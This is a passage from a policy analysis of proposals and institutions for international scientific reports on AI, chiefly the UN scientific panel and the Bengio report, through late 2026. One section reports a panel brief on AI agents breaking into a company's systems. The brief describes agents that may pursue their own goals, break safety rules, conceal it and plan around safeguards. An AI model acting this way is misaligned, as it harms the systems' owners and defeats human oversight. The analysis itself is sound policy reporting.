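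Another limit of an organisation run by scientists is that governments can be slow to act on its findings. This has happened with one of the council's own committees, which coordinates Antarctic research. Its findings on climate change in Antarctica are solid, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, which they called "initial indications" and meant only as comparisons between the candidates. They did not weight the criteria, so the table has no overall winner. Readers would choose the OECD if they care most about experience, or the science council if they care most about independence and wide membership.

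The OECD's "mixed" rating for inclusiveness also looks generous. Pouget and colleagues considered participation by the leading AI countries an absolute minimum, and they doubted that China could join the OECD's work as an equal partner. If they had applied that minimum strictly, the science council, which lacked the money, would have been the only plausible candidate.

The network's "strong" rating for robustness is also questionable. In December 2025, its members dropped the word "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to measuring and evaluating AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A network that can change its purpose so quickly is a risky host for a permanent report, though the change does not prove there was a political dispute.

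*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests a large academic conference on machine learning as the host, an option the comparison did not include. The conference would have plenty of expertise but no member governments.

So far none of the candidates has taken over. In early 2025 the UK agreed to provide the secretariat until countries chose a long-term home, according to the web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). For the 2026 edition, the British institute was still sharing that work with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

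### Getting data from companies

Whoever hosted the report, its writers would need information that companies do not publish, such as test results, figures on how people use AI systems, and evidence of harm. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries collect it. A company would give its data to an intermediary, which would remove or combine sensitive details before passing the data to researchers. Research groups would then not each have to negotiate with every company, and the data would be more consistent.

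Governments could require companies to report, or offer "safe harbour" rules that protect companies from some legal consequences of what they disclose. Safety institutes seemed well placed to act as intermediaries, though companies might be warier of those with regulatory powers, such as the EU's AI Office. One participant in the July workshop said companies were interested in taking part. The paper gives little further detail.

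An intermediary can protect trade secrets, but it cannot tell what a company has left out. If reporting is voluntary, companies with bad results have a reason to withhold them, and the data will make AI look safer than it is. Reporting requirements would reduce this problem, but only governments can impose them, and the companies are concentrated in a few countries. The idea was still a proposal in September 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper based on another expert workshop, called for a neutral centre to store and share information on AI risks and warned that developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

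### Connecting the two reports

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to support each other without becoming dependent. The UN could draw on the scientists' technical work, and UN recognition would give that work more political weight. They suggested a memorandum of understanding in which the UN would formally request the yearly report and explain how it would use the findings. The two organisations could also give each other membership or observer status, hold joint events at the AI summits, and share advisers, experts or staff.

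The proposal advised against closer ties between the two reports because waiting for a UN decision would delay the independent report, and pressure to make the findings match would threaten its independence. It also advised the UN not to rely on the independent report alone for its account of advanced AI, because countries with little say in that report might then reject the UN's as well.

A good report can also have influence without any formal link. The British government's 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change was not a UN document, but the UN used it widely.

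Bengio and colleagues have since narrowed the 2026 edition, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The two projects also share their most prominent expert. At a United Nations briefing in July 2026, Bengio was introduced as co-chair of the UN panel, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. This overlap should help each group know what the other is doing, but it also gives readers who distrust Bengio less reason to see the reports as independent of each other.

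### Are two reports better than one?

The two reports may contradict each other, and Pouget and colleagues did not explain what should happen then. Suppose the scientists found that new AI models gave real help to people building biological weapons, while the governments negotiating the UN summary called the evidence mixed. A government that opposed regulation could then quote the UN summary, which is a form of the forum shopping Klein and Patrick had warned about. Even so, having two reports may be better than having only the negotiated one, because the public could compare them and ask why they differ.

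The reports would also compete for experts, money and ministers' attention. Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to work on both, which would help with coordination but add to the workload of a small group. Small countries would have two processes to follow. If the UN report took five years, five editions of the independent report could appear in the meantime, so parts of the UN text would be out of date before governments approved it.

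One of the paper's main contributors later helped design a single process that would avoid some of these problems. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a yearly UN report by experts with no direct ties to governments or industry. A council of 40 member states would approve the report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would also require a two-thirds vote. Four working groups, including one on the capabilities and risks of AI, would publish separate reports between the yearly ones.

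This design suggests that much of the delay at bodies like the IPCC comes from the need for consensus, and that governments could approve a report every year under a different voting rule. The scientists would still have less independence than Bengio has, because a large enough majority of governments could rewrite any finding. Morse and colleagues accepted this in return for more political support.

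Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. They did not specify whether governments would have to approve it. They also did not explain why it would be the most viable, but the likely reason is political, since nearly every country belongs to the UN and its members were already negotiating a panel. Pouget and colleagues said such a report would have less technical depth on advanced AI, the subject they thought most in need of a fast and independent assessment.

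## What governments built, September 2024 to December 2026

A month after the two-report paper appeared, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. The decision was part of the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Members also agreed to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It took them another eleven months to settle who would sit on the panel and how much control governments would have over it.

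### Negotiating the panel

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which opened on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. Their first draft, dated 19 March, divided the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee everything the panel published, and the General Assembly would elect an advisory committee of 40, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

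The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative responded on 28 April. Morse and colleagues wanted to replace the 40 advisers, who would have served as individuals, with a council of 40 member states that could amend the yearly report. They pointed out that the aviation and atomic energy agencies had governing boards of about this size. They also wanted the resolution to name four working groups, covering AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on economies and societies, access to it, and its use for the UN's development goals. The British AI safety institute would help lead the first group. This would keep the UN's work in line with the Bengio report and make the two easier to combine.

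CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* shows that by 15 May the negotiators' draft had a single panel of 40 experts and no council of states. Governments would still have chosen half of the 20-member committee that appointed the experts, but the final text dropped that committee too.

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute behind these changes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He writes that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominations, while rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance. They also wanted to limit UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and donations, to logistical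 support. Because governments could not agree on detailed operating rules, they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules.

Both sides welcomed the outcome. The EU said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, said nobody should mistake the group's flexibility for a compromise on its core priorities, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

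### Resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for a panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, taking account of expertise, region, gender and government nominations, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

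Each year the panel must produce one summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. It may add thematic briefs when it thinks they are needed. Like the Bengio report, its publications review existing research and make no policy recommendations. Military AI is outside the panel's mandate.

Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures or say when a member should withdraw from a topic. It also does not exclude people who work for AI companies, although Morse and colleagues had wanted them excluded from the main expert committee. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

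The resolution gives governments no right to approve the reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* confirms that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Governments keep indirect control because they appoint the members and can decide whether to continue the panel when they review the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, Guterres said that the UN's telecommunications agency, its technology office and UNESCO had reviewed the candidates. The United States demanded a vote on his list, which the Assembly would probably otherwise have approved without one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

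The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Inquirer also quotes the United States refusing to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complaining that the selection lacked transparency. The panel has no regulatory powers, so the objection about ceding authority applies better to what the United States feared the panel might become. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are nevertheless members.

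Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for developing countries to have a fair part in governing AI. China wanted the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue. The UK urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it believed the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank.

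### The preliminary report

The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March. They then met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva.

The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and the direction of progress
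- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, technical systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's main warning, as summarised on its *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and it found growing evidence that AI agents already violate instructions. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for clear evidence, they may be too late to act on it. The panel cited the 2026 edition of the Bengio report for this point.

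Much of the rest concerns inequality between countries. By one estimate, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. AI systems also work poorly in most languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A report limited to the dangers of the most advanced systems could easily have omitted this kind of risk.

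The panel also said it could not yet establish whether faster work on individual tasks will add up to growth across whole economies, or how AI will change the labour market. AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but the size of the risk and the conditions that would lead to a deliberate pandemic are poorly understood. Evidence is also limited on AI's environmental harm, its supply chain and its long-term effects on people and societies. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence of how well they work.

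In one passage, the panel comes close to giving policy advice. It calls for more sustained talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. The suggestion is mild, but it favours the UN, which houses the panel's secretariat.

### The brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems that summer. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for losing control of an AI system, all of which had been present in the break-in: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it.

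The panel gave two explanations of the incident. The simpler is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. Better security would help in the first case, but in the second, a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not consider the uncertainty reassuring.

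The brief came out within months of the incident, in time for the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. The panel released it as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. They are therefore useful as warnings but less suitable as a settled account of the evidence.

### The dispute over funding and independence

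The preliminary report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, for money and other help. A week after it appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not disclosed the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or the interests of individual members. They stressed that this was not evidence that donors had captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

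Tucker and colleagues also criticized the panel's methods. The panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, but the panel presented a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. The interim edition of the Bengio report did better, describing competing expert views on the pace of progress and printing a formal dissent. Tucker and colleagues also found no explanation of how the panel had chosen its priorities, and noted that its emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. Like the UK in February, they wanted the panel to publish rules for reaching conclusions.

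On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) made a more serious allegation in the British newspaper Byline Times, claiming that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*. An acknowledged conflict does not show that a donor influenced any finding. A disclosure system is supposed to bring conflicts to light, so the UN should be judged on how it then handled them.

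On that point, Kahl (2026) holds up the UN's procedure as a good example in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay critical of how the British government manages Bengio's various roles. According to Kahl, the UN assessed candidates' declarations before nominating them and agreed on remedies where necessary, including withdrawal from particular work. This procedure gives better protection than the resolution requires, but it would be more convincing if the public could see the declarations, as it can at the European Medicines Agency, which Tucker and colleagues cite as a model.

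The panel's first comprehensive report is due for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact in its session that begins later that year.

### The Bengio report after 2024

While UN members negotiated, the Bengio report became a regular publication. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Two short updates followed in October and November, one on new capabilities and their implications for risk and the other on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition appeared in February 2026. The British institute still shared the secretariat with Mila, and the UK awarded Mila a £720,000 contract without competition. Kahl reports that the government justified this by citing Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio, who needed writers answerable to him as chair.

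The advisory panel of national nominees remained broad, and China continued to take part, but the panel lost its most important member, the United States. The United States had a nominee for the interim edition but declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed when the report appeared. It thus withheld support from both international assessments within the same month, although American companies build many of the systems being assessed.

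The future of the series is uncertain. Bengio's last documented term as chair ended on 31 March 2026, and Kahl found no record of a renewal. Bengio himself is the main link between the series and the UN project. The UN resolution does not mention his report, and the joint working group that Morse and colleagues had suggested was never set up.

### Comparison with the two-report paper

Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad report that governments would help write and a narrow one by independent scientists. Two reports now exist, but independent experts wrote both.

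| | Proposal of August 2024 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **UN report** | | |
| Authors | Scientists and officials together | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
| Governments' role | Negotiate the scope and help write the text | Set a general mandate and appoint the experts |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | Every year, with extra briefs |
| Subjects | Benefits and a wide range of risks | The same, except military AI |
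| **Independent report** | | |
| Control of the text | An international group of academics | Bengio, as chair |
| Timing | At least once a year | Two full editions and two updates |
| Subjects | Risks of advanced AI | The same, since the 2026 edition |
| Host | A permanent one with long-term funding | The UK, as an interim arrangement |
| **Link between them** | A formal agreement, with some shared experts | No agreement in the UN resolution; Bengio has led both |

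The proposal was most accurate about subject matter, since the UN's report is broad and the Bengio report has become narrower to complement it. The proposal was least accurate about the role of governments. Pouget and colleagues had thought political support would depend on governments having the power to negotiate the text, but governments gave up that power.

This weakens the original reason for having two reports. If governments do not approve the UN's text, countries no longer need a second report to learn what scientists would say without political interference. The UN panel has also started doing the work intended for the independent report, with a September brief that quickly assessed a risk from advanced AI. The Bengio report still covers that subject in more depth, and it has a separate sponsor in case UN members end or restrict the panel. But Bengio leads both, so a mistaken judgement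 of his could affect both.

### Was the UN slow?

Pouget and colleagues expected a UN report to take years. It took about 21 months, counting from the Global Digital Compact. Most of that time went into creating the panel. The Assembly appointed its members almost 17 months after the Compact, and the panel published its report less than five months later. The IPCC took roughly two years from its founding to its first report.

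The panel wrote quickly largely because governments had no part in the writing. The interim edition of the Bengio report, which also needed no government approval, took about six months. At the IPCC, by contrast, member countries still cannot agree on when the next reports should appear. Pouget and colleagues were forecasting the speed of a report negotiated by officials, which UN members chose not to produce. Their forecast is therefore untested, but the panel's speed fits their view that negotiation slows reports down.

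Giving up government approval explains only part of the panel's speed. The panel called its report preliminary and a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the IPCC puts its drafts through several rounds of review before publication. The 2027 report will be a better test, because the panel will have had time for outside review and governments will be deciding whether to keep the panel.

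Pouget and colleagues also warned that a UN report by scientists alone might lack political support. The American vote is weak evidence for this, because the United States objected to the UN working on AI at all, and a right to approve the text would probably not have changed its vote. The warning applies better to the developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership and accepted a smaller role for governments than they had asked for.
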